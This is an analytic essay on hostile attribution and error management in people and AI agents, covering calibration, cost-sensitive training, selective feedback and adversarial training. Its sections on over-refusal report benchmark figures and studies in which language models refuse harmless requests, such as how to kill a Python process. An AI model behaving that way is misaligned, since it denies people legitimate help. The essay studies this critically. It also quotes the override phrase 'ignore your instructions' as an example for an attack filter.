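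Hyperactive agency detection applies the same reasoning to events with no visible person behind them. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that someone who finds twigs in a suspiciously neat pattern is better off assuming that a person arranged them, and staying alert, than ignoring them. He used the idea to explain belief in gods. This judgement comes before hostile attribution, because people must suppose that someone acted before they can ask why. A security agent that finds a corrupted file must also judge whether someone acted, since the cause may be an intruder or a failing disk.

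### Cautious choices without false beliefs

The main objection to the theory is that unequal error costs justify caution even when an agent's beliefs are accurate, as they did for the high-stakes buying agent. A false belief, unlike a cautious rule, will also mislead its holder in every other decision that depends on the same fact.

In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue that real brains cannot accurately estimate the probabilities and consequences of errors, though they accept that an animal that could would need only a cautious policy. Nobody keeps reliable records of how often each kind of error happens and how bad its eventual consequences are, and combining these quantities takes effort and invites further mistakes. An exaggerated sense of danger can produce much the same behaviour faster and with less effort.

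Selection also works in small steps, each of which must help immediately. It could have reached a biased belief by slightly changing existing mechanisms and then become stuck there, even if an accurate belief combined with a cautious rule for acting would have been better. McKay and Efferson's mathematical work supports part of this reply by showing that departures from Bayesian belief can be useful when something limits Bayesian updating.

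These are good reasons why false beliefs might have evolved, but they do not show that false beliefs about hostile intent did. The logic of error management works equally well without beliefs. Johnson and colleagues describe a model of "superstitious" behaviour, developed by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, that applies even to bacteria, which can flee from harmless things without having any beliefs about them.

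Some of the limits that Johnson and colleagues list matter less in software. A program can store a probability and a cost as separate numbers and multiply them with almost no computation, so it has less need of a shortcut. But training a neural network, like natural selection, proceeds by small steps. Each training step slightly reduces the penalty on the training examples. If exaggerating the danger is the nearest way to reduce that penalty, the network may learn to exaggerate.

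### How a biased belief resists the truth

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) compares the effects of unequal costs and biased belief in one model. A group of people faces a situation that is either dangerous or safe, and they decide one after another how to treat it. Each person first receives a private signal, which is informative but sometimes wrong, and uses it to update a prior by Bayes' rule. People usually choose the option with the higher expected payoff, but sometimes choose the other by mistake. Those who decide later also learn from the earlier choices.

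A biased person in this model reasons correctly from faulty perceptions. He sometimes perceives a reassuring signal as alarming, and does not know that he does this.

Here, unequal costs lower the decision threshold without changing beliefs, and the threshold falls most steeply when the costs first become unequal, as Efferson and colleagues prove in their supplement.

The bias can push beliefs away from the truth, but only under a certain condition. Suppose the situation is safe. Let q be the probability with which people think their signals are correct, and let a be the amount by which the bias reduces the true share of reassuring signals. On average, belief in the danger rises only while it is below

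a/(2q − 1).

The formula compares the share of alarming signals people get with the share they expect. In a safe situation, they get a share of 1 − q + a. People who put the probability of danger at p expect a share of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Their belief in the danger tends to rise when alarms come more often than they expect and to fall when alarms come less often. The two shares are equal when p = a/(2q − 1).

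Suppose people think their signals are 90% reliable, so they expect 10% of signals to be alarming when all is well. A bias of 10 percentage points raises the actual rate to 20%. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 12.5% expects 20% of signals to be alarming, so belief in the danger tends to fall above that level and rise below it. A group that started out nearly sure of the danger would still move most of the way towards the truth, but it could never become confident that it was safe.

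The same bias does more damage when the evidence is weaker. If people think their signals are only 60% reliable, a bias of 10 points means that belief in the danger stops falling at 50% instead of 12.5%. A bias of 20 points raises that level to 100%. Alarms then make up 60% of the signals in a safe situation, the share people expect in a dangerous one, so belief in the danger tends to grow from any starting point. Without bias, the level is zero and beliefs move towards the truth on average.

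Ambiguous provocations are weak evidence by definition, so in hostile attribution even a modest bias could outweigh the evidence. A boy who slightly misreads faces might learn that his openly friendly classmates mean well, yet grow more and more certain that the hard-to-read ones are enemies. The formula does not require the bias to have evolved, so it would also apply to an AI agent that misread signs without knowing it, provided that the agent updated its beliefs as it went along.

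Efferson and colleagues also simulated lines of 201 decision-makers. When the situation was safe, the decision-makers' beliefs moved consistently in the wrong direction only if they were biased. But when errors had unequal costs, most decision-makers could treat a safe situation as dangerous while hardly believing that it was.

### An experiment with red and blue guesses

The researchers then tested the model on 670 people at the University of Zurich. In each round, a monitor rolled a die within earshot of the others, and the result set the hidden colour to red with probability one third and blue with probability two thirds. Up to 34 people guessed the colour in turn, each with a private signal that was right 60% of the time.

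In half of the design, a right guess earned three Swiss francs and a wrong one lost three, so the two errors cost the same. In the other half, the stakes doubled when the colour was red, so missing red cost 12 francs compared with guessing right, while missing blue still cost six.

This two-to-one difference lowers the threshold for guessing red from 50% to 33%. Bayes' rule gives the probability of red after each signal, which determines the best guess for someone who cannot see others' guesses.

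| Private signal | Probability of red | Best guess with equal costs | Best guess when missing red costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 43% | Blue | Red |
| Blue | 25% | Blue | Blue |

Someone who followed the table would never guess red when costs were equal, and would guess it about 47% of the time when they were unequal. The actual share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%, an increase of 42 percentage points, which is close to the 47 or so that accurate beliefs would produce. People guessed red somewhat more often than the ideal in both cases, perhaps through carelessness when costs were equal and dislike of the largest possible loss when they were unequal.

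The experiment also included wording meant to trigger hyperactive agency detection. Some participants read a neutral description of their payoffs, such as "Your income falls". For others, the description of the red outcome mentioned someone who would "punish" or "reward" them. Mentioning an agent had no detectable effect, although it should have produced more red guesses if evolution has primed people to guard against hidden agents.

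This null result is weak evidence against an evolved bias. In the simplest condition, the wording raised red guesses by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 21 points to a rise of about 7. Efferson and colleagues accept that the wording may have failed to activate a bias that people do have, or activated it too weakly to detect. The participants had also just heard a die being rolled to choose the colour, which gave them little reason to suspect anyone. However, Efferson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maij and colleagues that looked for hyperactive agency detection in threatening situations and found no evidence of it either.

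In some sessions, people could see the earlier guesses, which had no reliable effect on the average number of red guesses. But when costs were unequal, people followed each other, so some groups settled largely on red and others largely on blue. An error could thus become a group habit without any individual being especially suspicious.

These results weaken the claim that human suspicion needs an evolved module, a mental mechanism that selection shaped to detect enemies. Just by weighing consequences, people can come to strongly favour the safer error within minutes, even in a task their ancestors never faced. Many false alarms are therefore poor evidence of a module. But the participants were guessing colours rather than judging people's motives, and nobody asked them what they believed. People may still have a module that distorts their beliefs about enemies in particular. To find it,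 researchers would need to show that suspicion persists when the consequences of each error and the available information are the same.

The choice bias can therefore arise without evolution, in people or in AI. The next question is whether training can also produce the belief bias.

### How developers build in the costs

Engineers call training with unequal penalties for different errors cost-sensitive learning. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) lists three ways to apply these penalties. Developers can include them in the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), change the mix of training examples, or train the system as usual and move its decision threshold afterwards.

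Moving the threshold does not change the system's probability estimates. It works well if those estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the cases scored at 8% turn out to be hostile. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that with calibrated estimates, a change in error costs requires only a new threshold.

Training on prediction alone encourages calibrated probabilities. A common penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. The average penalty is always lowest when the system reports the true frequency. For example, 8.4% of the sellers who ask for advance payment are hostile. A system that reports 8.4% for each of them has an average penalty of 0.29. Reporting 1% raises the average to 0.40, because each of the few frauds then adds a large penalty, and reporting 65% raises it to 1.00.

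Language models get most of their early training by predicting text, which rewards accurate probabilities about what people write rather than how they behave. A model could predict thrillers perfectly and learn from them that strangers usually mean harm.

Rewards for actions put much less pressure on beliefs. Suppose developers train the buying agent by deducting 20 points for every fraud and one point for every honest seller it turns away. An agent that estimates an 8.4% chance of hostility and refuses above 4.8% will score the same as one that estimates 65% and refuses above 50%. These rewards don't push the agent to exaggerate the danger, since lowering the refusal threshold is enough, and they don't correct an exaggeration as long as the agent makes the right choices.

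### When the penalty reaches the belief

Training a system with heavier penalties for more harmful errors can distort the probabilities it reports. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) trained networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed it. They weighted errors on pneumonia cases the same as other errors, nine times as heavily, or 99 times as heavily. The networks' scores were accurate only with equal weights, and they overstated the risk of pneumonia more as the weights became more unequal.

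Under their formula for the distortion, making misses z times as bad multiplies the system's reported odds of hostility by z, where the odds are the probability of hostility divided by the probability of harmlessness. If the high-stakes agent had learned in this way with z at 20, it would correctly work out that a seller had an 8.4% chance of being hostile but report 65%. The misread-sign agent also reports 65%, because of a false belief. Asking for a probability, which usually distinguishes the two agents, would fail here.

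Caplin and colleagues knew the weights, so they could undo the distortion by running the formula backwards. The corrected scores were accurate. The networks had evidently learned the right probabilities, and the unequal penalties had changed only the scores they reported. This is good evidence that even heavy penalties can leave the underlying belief intact, at least in an image classifier.

The person who sets the threshold may not know that the scores already include the costs. An operator who applies the 4.8% threshold to the high-stakes agent's inflated scores counts the costs twice. Even sellers who show no warning sign, whose true probability of being hostile is about 0.25%, get a score of 4.9%. This is just above the threshold, so the agent will refuse every seller in the market.

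Changing the mix of examples has a similar effect. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) explains that if a class is overrepresented in the training data, the system will overestimate that class's probability unless someone corrects for it. Developers who add extra attacks to the training data to prevent misses therefore also make attacks appear more common than they are.

Error costs can also affect beliefs when a system has limited capacity. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models training as a process in which the penalty determines which distinctions are worth learning. If refusing everything that looks alarming already avoids most of the penalty, a system gains little by learning to tell alarming but harmless cases from dangerous ones. Its estimate might still be right for the group as a whole, as 8.4% is for sellers who want advance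 payment. But it would overestimate the danger from each person whom a system that had learned the distinction could have recognised as harmless.

An agent whose error costs never change in training also has no need to separate the probability of an attack from its seriousness, because a single measure of alarm will do for both. This may help to explain why the small language models in Yamin's experiments changed their stated probabilities when they learned the costs, though the experiments did not identify the cause. If this explanation is right, varying the costs between cases in training should help, because relying on a single measure would then lead to wrong choices.

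### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, is the best place to look for these effects in current AI. Developers generally consider helping a poisoner worse than refusing to help a toxicologist, so they accept some false alarms.

How often models refuse harmless requests depends greatly on the subject. On ordinary medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) reports explicit refusals in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's answers and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4 to 2.8% on XSTest, an older set of harmless questions with alarming wording, and 15.2 to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the harmless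 ones and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7%, though the test had only 12 harmless prompts, each asked five times.

Error costs would explain part of this pattern. A developer may want the model to refuse a biology request that could conceivably contribute to a weapon, even when the probability of harm is very low. Opus 4.7 could then behave as it does while estimating that nearly everyone who asks is an honest scientist. But harmless requests also resemble harmful ones more closely in some cases than in others, and the harder tests use prompts chosen for that resemblance. A system that is bad at telling the two apart will refuse more harmless requests at any threshold.

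Some refusals come from a separate system rather than the language model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts, a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of the time, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals that might have been attributed to the model's suspicion. Researchers need to exclude these blocks when they use refusals to measure how a model judges its users.

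### What training teaches models to refuse

The usual way to stop a model from giving harmful answers is to train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, did this with three small open models, mixing 1,000 such pairs with 20,000 ordinary examples. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The two rates rose together during training. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

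Lu and colleagues traced this to how the models represented the requests. They found that learning a response to a harmful request strongly affected the models' responses to harmless requests that sounded similar. When they first trained the models to separate the two groups, over-refusal fell and the models still refused the harmful requests. Unequal error costs alone would not explain this result, because separating the groups changed what the models could distinguish but not the refusal training.

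Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that even the wording of refusals in the training data affects how often a model answers harmless questions. A typical refusal consists of a stock apology followed by a reason. They trained models on the same harmful requests, paired with the apology, the reason or both. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest when trained with both, 71% when trained with only the reason, and 80% when the reason named the specific wrongful act. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 2% to about 5%.

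The model trained on both the stock apology and the reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, citing the potential for harm. The model trained only on the reasons gave instructions. Kim and Kim conclude that a stock apology teaches a model to connect refusal with surface features of a request. The phrases in safety training are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined one large collection and found that 4.8% of two-word sequences in the refusals were distinct, compared with 20.5% in ordinary answers.

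Kim and Kim used the same mix of requests in every condition and did not change the relative seriousness of the two errors, yet the share of harmless questions that the model refused fell from 61% to 20%. This drop sacrificed little safety, so much of the model's over-refusal was a failure to tell harmless requests from harmful ones rather than prudent caution.

### Alarming words and suspected malice

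A model that refuses a harmless request may have concluded that the user means harm, or just reacted to a word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse. Replacing a single word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word made almost no difference. The synonym did not change the user's purpose, so a model that had refused because it had worked out that purpose should have refused again. But in most cases the refusals remained, so single words are only part of the explanation.

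In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found signs of both mechanisms. They collected 2,390 requests that students had sent to language models during a competition in which teams defend computer networks from professional attackers. Every request was for legitimate defence, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest.

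However, a list of such words predicted the models' refusals poorly, while a numerical summary of each request's overall content predicted them much better. The models, which date from 2024, seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to attacks, and the vocabulary was one sign of that resemblance.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised defenders and 11.6% of requests without that claim. When the researchers removed the claim from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of requests that contained both the claim and attack vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have taken the claim for a trick, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

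This is the closest the research on over-refusal comes to hostile attribution, because a fact that should have cleared the user counted against him. The inference may even be sound in training if attackers make such claims more often than honest users do, though it was wrong in a competition without dishonest users. Campbell and colleagues also suggest that the claim may have led to refusals without any judgment about the user, merely by signaling that the topic is sensitive. The models gave no estimates of the students' intentions, so the refusals don't show which explanation is right.

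The reasons models give for refusing are not much help. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), most models justify refusals mainly on ethical grounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time. A moral objection may suggest that the user has bad intentions, but a model can also object to an act without suspecting the person asking about it. And if training taught the model a standard explanation, that explanation reveals little about how the model reached its decision.

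A better test would ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the sender of each request is to intend harm. If the model gave low probabilities for the requests it refused, it would resemble the high-stakes agent. If it gave high probabilities that fell when a synonym replaced an alarming word, it would have inferred malice from the word. Current evidence on over-refusal strongly supports a choice bias and poor discrimination, but only suggests that models believe users are malicious.

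### Programs that assume the worst

Some programs behave as if others were hostile because their designers built in that assumption. Minimax, for example, is a rule that chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, ignoring how likely each outcome is. A buying agent that followed minimax would compare being defrauded, the worst result of dealing with a seller, with losing an honest seller, the worst result of refusing. If fraud is even slightly worse, the agent will refuse every seller it cannot rule out as a fraud. The threshold rule approaches this behaviour as z grows large, but minimax produces it whenever z is above one.

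In chess, assuming the worst of an opponent is reasonable, because whatever helps one player hurts the other. This assumption is much less accurate in games with three or more players, who mostly want to win for themselves. The paranoid algorithm, a search method for such games, still assumes that all the other players have joined forces against the program. This reduces the game to two sides, which lets the program skip many lines of play and look further ahead.

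Suppose the program can either offer another player a trade that would earn each of them five points or make a safe move worth one point. The paranoid algorithm predicts that the other player will refuse the trade, giving up five points of his own to deny the program five, so the program makes the safe move. The algorithm would make the same prediction even if he had accepted every such offer in a hundred earlier games.

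This goes further than a cautious threshold, because the program is wrong about what the other player will do and, in effect, about what he wants. The program has no anger, self-esteem or evolutionary history, and no experience that could have misled it. Whether this is hostile attribution depends on whether a fixed assumption can count as a reading of someone's intent. The program never evaluates a friendlier interpretation, and its designers know the assumption is often false but accept it because it makes the program faster. A learned agent could acquire a similar assumption without anyone choosing it, if it trained only against opponents whose sole aim was to defeat it.

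## Learning from skewed experience

The designers of the paranoid algorithm assumed that every other player was an enemy. An agent can also learn this assumption from experience, in two ways. The people it meets may be unlike those it will deal with later, as when a child grows up in a violent home or developers train an agent mainly against attackers. Or it may meet a fair sample of people but find out the truth only about those it chose to deal with. This is called selective feedback.

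### Children in hostile homes

If Dodge is right that a hostile home teaches a child to expect hostility, maltreated children should make more hostile attributions than others. The evidence is mixed. Three of the seven studies in *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind* found the bias in maltreated children. In one of these, by Dodge and colleagues, physically abused children made more hostile attributions than other children. Four years later, their difficulties in interpreting others accounted for a third of the effect of abuse on aggression. The researchers did not measure the children's intelligence, which might have explained part of the result.

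Parents may pass on a suspicious temperament through their genes as well as their behaviour. Johansson, Rötkönen and Jern (2020), in *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated by hostile attribution bias?*, examined this in 2,167 Finnish twins and their sisters. Women who reported more childhood maltreatment also made more hostile attributions, with a modest correlation of 0.15. The link fell to 0.05 when sisters were compared with each other and was 0.03 among identical twins, and neither figure was statistically significant. Most of the link therefore seems to come from something sisters share, either genes or a home.

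This weakens the claim that abuse itself causes the bias more than it weakens the claim that skewed experience does. If a father threatens both his twin daughters, both learn the same thing from it, and comparing them can't detect the effect. The estimate for identical twins is also imprecise. Its 95% interval, −0.13 to 0.20, includes the original estimate of 0.15.

### How a hostile expectation forms

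Smeijers, Bulten and Brazil proposed in 2019 that hostile biases in what people perceive, expect and attribute to others come from one learning process. *Working memory guidance of visual attention to threat in offenders* (Satmarean, Milne and Rowe, 2022) illustrates the idea with the example of a person whose heated arguments have repeatedly ended in fights. He comes to expect a fight, then looks for signs that the next argument resembles the earlier ones.

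The account uses a model of learning called the hierarchical Gaussian filter. At the lower level, the learner predicts whether the next encounter will be hostile. At the higher level, he holds a belief about how common hostility is at the moment, which can drift as the world changes. Buades-Rotger, Smeijers and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive and psychopathic traits are linked to the acquisition of stable but imprecise hostile expectations*, give the equations. The higher belief is a number, x, that corresponds to the logarithm of the odds of hostility. After each encounter it changes by

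(outcome − m) / (1/v + m(1 − m)),

where the outcome is 1 if the encounter was hostile and 0 if it was not, and m is the probability of hostility that the learner had predicted. The top of the fraction is his surprise. The quantity v is large when he is unsure of his belief or thinks that the level of danger changes quickly.

Suppose two people both expect hostility with a probability of 80%, and the encounter turns out to be friendly. If v is 1 for the first person, his estimate drops to 67%. If v is 0.1 for the second, his estimate drops only to 79%, so he will need many more friendly encounters than the first to change his mind.

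Buades-Rotger and colleagues tested the account with a shooting game. Participants, most of them students, saw a man with his hands behind his back and had to guess whether he would draw a gun or a phone. They could shoot or hold fire, then saw what he drew. One man drew a gun 80% of the time and another 20%, and these rates swapped several times over 160 trials. In some blocks of trials, participants also lost points for mistakes.

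In the blocks with a penalty, people who described themselves as more aggressive expected guns more strongly. They were also less certain of this belief and acted as if the danger changed more slowly. Buades-Rotger and colleagues conclude that aggressive people's hostile beliefs resist change. This does not clearly follow from the formula, because uncertainty makes a belief move more after each surprise, while expecting slow change makes it move less.

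The experiment is also weak evidence that a single process underlies all hostile biases. Expecting guns was not associated with hostile attributions in written stories about ambiguous acts, and Buades-Rotger and colleagues call the evidence for a common bias preliminary. The participants did not learn the game well either, since they shot the man who usually drew a phone in about half of their encounters with him.

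The equations don't refer to emotion, so a program that followed them could learn to expect hostility in the same way. Emotion may still affect the numbers that go into the equations. The prospect of losing points made participants expect more guns and update their beliefs faster, and Buades-Rotger and colleagues suggest that arousal may be the reason.

### Partners dropped by chance

In the shooting game, people saw the outcome whether or not they fired. Selective feedback, which depends on the choice made, can produce suspicion even when nobody is especially hostile. Suppose an agent deals repeatedly with many partners, each of whom cooperates 70% of the time and defects, by cheating or failing to deliver, the other 30%. The agent keeps a record for each partner and permanently stops dealing with anyone whose defections outnumber their cooperations.

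Let r be the probability that the agent ever drops a given partner. With probability 0.3 the partner defects at the first meeting, and the agent drops him at once. With probability 0.7 he cooperates and is one ahead. The agent will then drop him only if his lead falls by one, to zero, and later by one again. Each of these falls has probability r, because his behaviour doesn't depend on what happened before. So

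r = 0.3 + 0.7r².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7. A partner's lead grows by an average of 0.4 per meeting, so some partners never lose their lead. This rules out r = 1, which would mean that the agent eventually drops everybody. So r is 3/7, and the agent permanently drops about 43% of its partners, even though they are no worse than the ones it keeps.

More generally, if partners cooperate with probability p > 1/2, the agent drops (1 − p)/p of them. Even when partners cooperate 90% of the time, it drops one in nine.

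Of the partners the agent drops, seven in ten go after the first meeting and nine in ten within five. Dropping them also distorts the agent's beliefs. It learns that the partners it keeps cooperate about 70% of the time, but the recorded cooperation rate of every dropped partner stays permanently below 50%. If it averaged these rates, giving each partner equal weight, it would conclude that a typical partner cooperates only about 45% of the time.

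One remedy is a trial period. If the agent has to meet each partner ten times before it can drop him, the share of partners it ever drops falls from 43% to 11%. Another is forced exploration, in which the agent still deals with a dropped partner at, say, one in every 20 opportunities and takes him back once his record is level again. Recovery takes an average of 2.5 such meetings, or about 50 opportunities. The agent may later drop him again, but it doesn't shut any partner out permanently.

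The drawback is that the agent also keeps dealing with the partners it was right to drop. If it could instead watch how its former partners treat others, it would get the same information without the risk. After 20 observed meetings, fewer than 2% of partners would have more defections than cooperations on record.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses the effect to explain why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change. Even a learner with no preference for caution will end up avoiding whatever first went badly, so this behaviour need not come from a cautious character or culture, as is usually assumed.

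The effect depends on learners correcting overestimates more than underestimates. They keep choosing what they overrate and so discover their mistake, but they avoid what they underrate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who choose a disliked option less often without giving it up, because they still gather less evidence about what they underrate.

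Whether this is a belief bias in McKay and Efferson's sense depends on how the agent reasons from its records. A Bayesian agent that started with an accurate idea of how partners vary would not be too pessimistic on average, whichever partners it chose to meet. It would lower its estimate of a partner only a little after a single defection. The agent in the example goes wrong because it judges a partner by one meeting alone. Selective feedback can still mislead an ideal reasoner that starts with a false prior, because it may not get the evidence to correct it.

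### Cynicism about strangers

The best-known human evidence, *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010), concerns false priors of this sort. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. Some participants learned how every stranger had behaved, others learned this only about the strangers they trusted, and the rest got no feedback.

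Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap* summarizes the experiment. The 120 participants judged 56 videos and thought that 52% of the strangers would share the winnings, but 80% did. Among participants who got feedback on every stranger, the estimate rose to 71%. Those who got feedback only on the strangers they trusted stayed more cynical, much like those who got none.

The experiment is good evidence that selective feedback preserves cynicism, but it does not show where the cynicism came from, because participants were already cynical when they arrived. According to Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, others have attributed it to error management, meaning that people err towards suspicion because trusting a cheat seems worse than snubbing an honest person. Both explanations could be true, since evolution or upbringing could make people start out too suspicious and selective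 feedback could keep them that way. But if the bias evolved, full feedback still removed most of it within one session.

People's behaviour is less cynical than their beliefs. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two studies in which each participant could keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, who would then receive $20 and could return $10. Participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, while the true figures were 79% and 90%. Given those estimates and the odds they demanded for a similar bet, only 30% should have passed the money on, but 64% and 56% did.

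Dunning and colleagues think people trust strangers partly because refusing would insult them. If so, good manners make people deal with strangers they privately doubt, which is a kind of forced exploration. An AI agent that simply followed its estimates would trust less often than people with the same beliefs, and would have fewer chances to find out that its estimates were wrong.

This makes it harder to explain why people stay cynical. People who trust more than half the strangers they meet, and are usually right to, should see plenty of evidence that strangers are honest. Perhaps they credit this to their skill in choosing whom to trust, and still think badly of everyone else.

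### A neural network that avoids good beans

People attend more to bad events than to good ones, and they brood on the bad ones, so human experiments can't isolate the effect of selective feedback. A simple neural network does neither. In *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) had one play a computer game designed for people. The player sees beans that vary in shape and number of speckles. Good beans provide energy and bad ones use it up. The player decides whether to eat each bean, and finds out which kind it is only by eating it.

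In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook found that human players learned to recognise bad beans better than good ones. Players also applied what they had learned about bad beans to similar-looking new beans more readily than what they had learned about good ones. Telling players the value of every bean, including those they did not eat, removed the difference in learning, but encouraging them to be more adventurous did not.

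The network had three layers of simple units and learned by adjusting the connections between them. The researchers showed it 18 good beans and 18 bad ones 5,000 times each, and repeated every test with ten networks. When a network was given the value of every bean, it classified all 36 correctly. When it was given the values of only the beans it ate, it avoided nearly all the bad ones but recognised only 12.6 of the 18 good ones on average. It also rated beans it had never seen more negatively than the fully informed network did.

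This result counts against the argument from missing causes. The network had no anger, self-esteem or evolutionary history, and good beans added as much energy as bad beans took away. Its only drive was a simple counterpart of hunger, which made it more likely to eat as its energy fell. It still developed false negative beliefs, only because it did not try beans it predicted would be bad. A bean has no intentions, so the network was learning something closer to threat inference than to hostile attribution.

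Eiser and colleagues then added a random element, so that the network occasionally ate beans it predicted were bad. It still recognised only 12.6 good beans. Occasional exploration worked in the example of the dropped partners because the agent kept a separate record for each partner. The network learned about kinds of beans, so finding one good bean did little to change its prediction for the whole kind. An agent that groups people by nationality or writing style could have the same problem.

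A much stronger push to eat did solve the problem. Networks that kept taking risks even when they had plenty of energy recognised all 18 good beans. But some networks ran out of energy, or "died", early in training, before they had learned enough. Nine died for every ten that survived. An agent that can safely make only a few mistakes may therefore be unable to explore enough to correct its suspicions.

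In another version, each refusal counted as weak evidence that the bean had been bad. The network recognised no fewer good beans, but it rated the beans it avoided even more negatively. The researchers gave each refusal a tenth of the weight of real feedback, because at full weight the network could not have distinguished right refusals from wrong ones. Developers could easily make the mistake of using full weight. If a security filter records every message it blocks as an attack, and they later retrain it on those records, the filter will be trained as if every block had been correct.

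### False beliefs that survive selective feedback

Selective feedback protects some false beliefs better than others. Suppose the buying agents from the earlier example learn the truth only about sellers they deal with. Out of 1,000 sellers, the agent with the wrong prior deals with the 786 who do not demand advance payment. It expects about 40 of them to be hostile but finds that only two are. If it is still learning, it should soon lower its prior, even though it never deals with anyone it suspects.

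The misread-sign agent deals with the same 786 sellers, expects one or two to be hostile, and also finds two. Its dealings give it no reason to doubt itself, because it refuses every seller who could prove it wrong about advance payment. The only remaining clue is that 214 sellers demanded advance payment when it expected 28, but it could take this to mean that more frauds have entered the market.

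If this agent dealt with one in 20 of the sellers it distrusts, it would try about 11. It would expect seven of them to be hostile, but only about one would be. If its belief were true, the chance of finding so few would be around one in 5,000, so this small trial should be enough to correct the belief.

A company that loses little from a fraud benefits from the trial, because it gains about ten honest sellers. If a fraud is as bad as losing 20 honest sellers, the company loses the equivalent of about eight by running the trial. Banks face the same choice when they decide whether to let a few suspicious payments through to check their fraud detectors. The more harmful a miss is, the greater the loss from testing whether the suspicion is justified.

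### Partners who are still learning

Reinforcement-learning agents explore by sometimes acting at random. Exploring helps the agent that does it but can mislead any other agent learning at the same time. Suppose two warehouse robots must each choose between lifting a heavy crate and carrying small boxes. If both lift the crate, each earns 10 points. If only one does, it drops the crate and loses 10. Carrying boxes earns 2 points whatever the other robot does.

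Early in training, each robot chooses at random. Lifting then succeeds half the time and earns an average of zero, so each robot learns to carry boxes instead. Once both have learned this, any attempt to lift will almost certainly fail, which seems to confirm that lifting is a bad idea. Lifting is worthwhile only with a partner who lifts more than 60% of the time, and neither robot ever lifts that often.

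Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Each robot estimates the value of lifting from its results across everything the partner happens to do, including moves the partner will soon stop making. In effect, it treats the partner's exploratory moves as a settled policy. This closely resembles hostile attribution, in which a person mistakes an accident for a deliberate act, though the robots need no concept of intent.

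Lenient learning corrects the error by having agents ignore many bad outcomes early in training. In one version, an agent judges an action by the best of several recent results. If a robot tries lifting three times with a random partner, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 87.5%. The best of the three results averages 7.5 points, well above the 2 points for carrying boxes, so both robots learn to lift. The agents become less lenient as training goes on and their partners' behaviour settles.

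An agent that stayed lenient would be easy to exploit. If its partner deliberately let go of the crate half the time, it would keep lifting for an average of 0 points when it could earn 2 by working alone. Leniency therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. It suits settings where the other agents are new and share the same goal, and is dangerous where some of them are attackers.

### Training against attackers

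Developers often train AI systems on attacks, because a system that has never encountered one is easy to fool. They may collect messages written to trick a model, or pit an agent against opponents that look for its weaknesses. This adversarial training can distort what a system learns about harmless people in two ways.

Training data with too high a share of attacks makes attacks seem more common than they are. Suppose developers train a filter on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages. A phrase such as "ignore your instructions" appears in 60% of the attacks and 0.3% of the harmless messages, including some newsletters about computer security. In the training data, 99.5% of messages with this phrase are attacks. If only one message in 1,000 is an attack once the filter is in use, 17% of messages with the phrase will be attacks.

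Adversarial training data can also leave out harmless examples that resemble attacks. If a phrase found in attacks never appears in the harmless messages, a filter may learn that only attackers use it, and correcting for how common attacks are will not help. Similarly, the models that Lu and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests also began to refuse harmless ones that sounded like them.

An agent's own behaviour can make its suspicions come true. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that has trained only against opponents who always defect will learn to defect as well. If it then plays 100 rounds with a partner who cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move, the partner will defect from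 the second round on. The agent gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. It would have got 300 if it had cooperated throughout.

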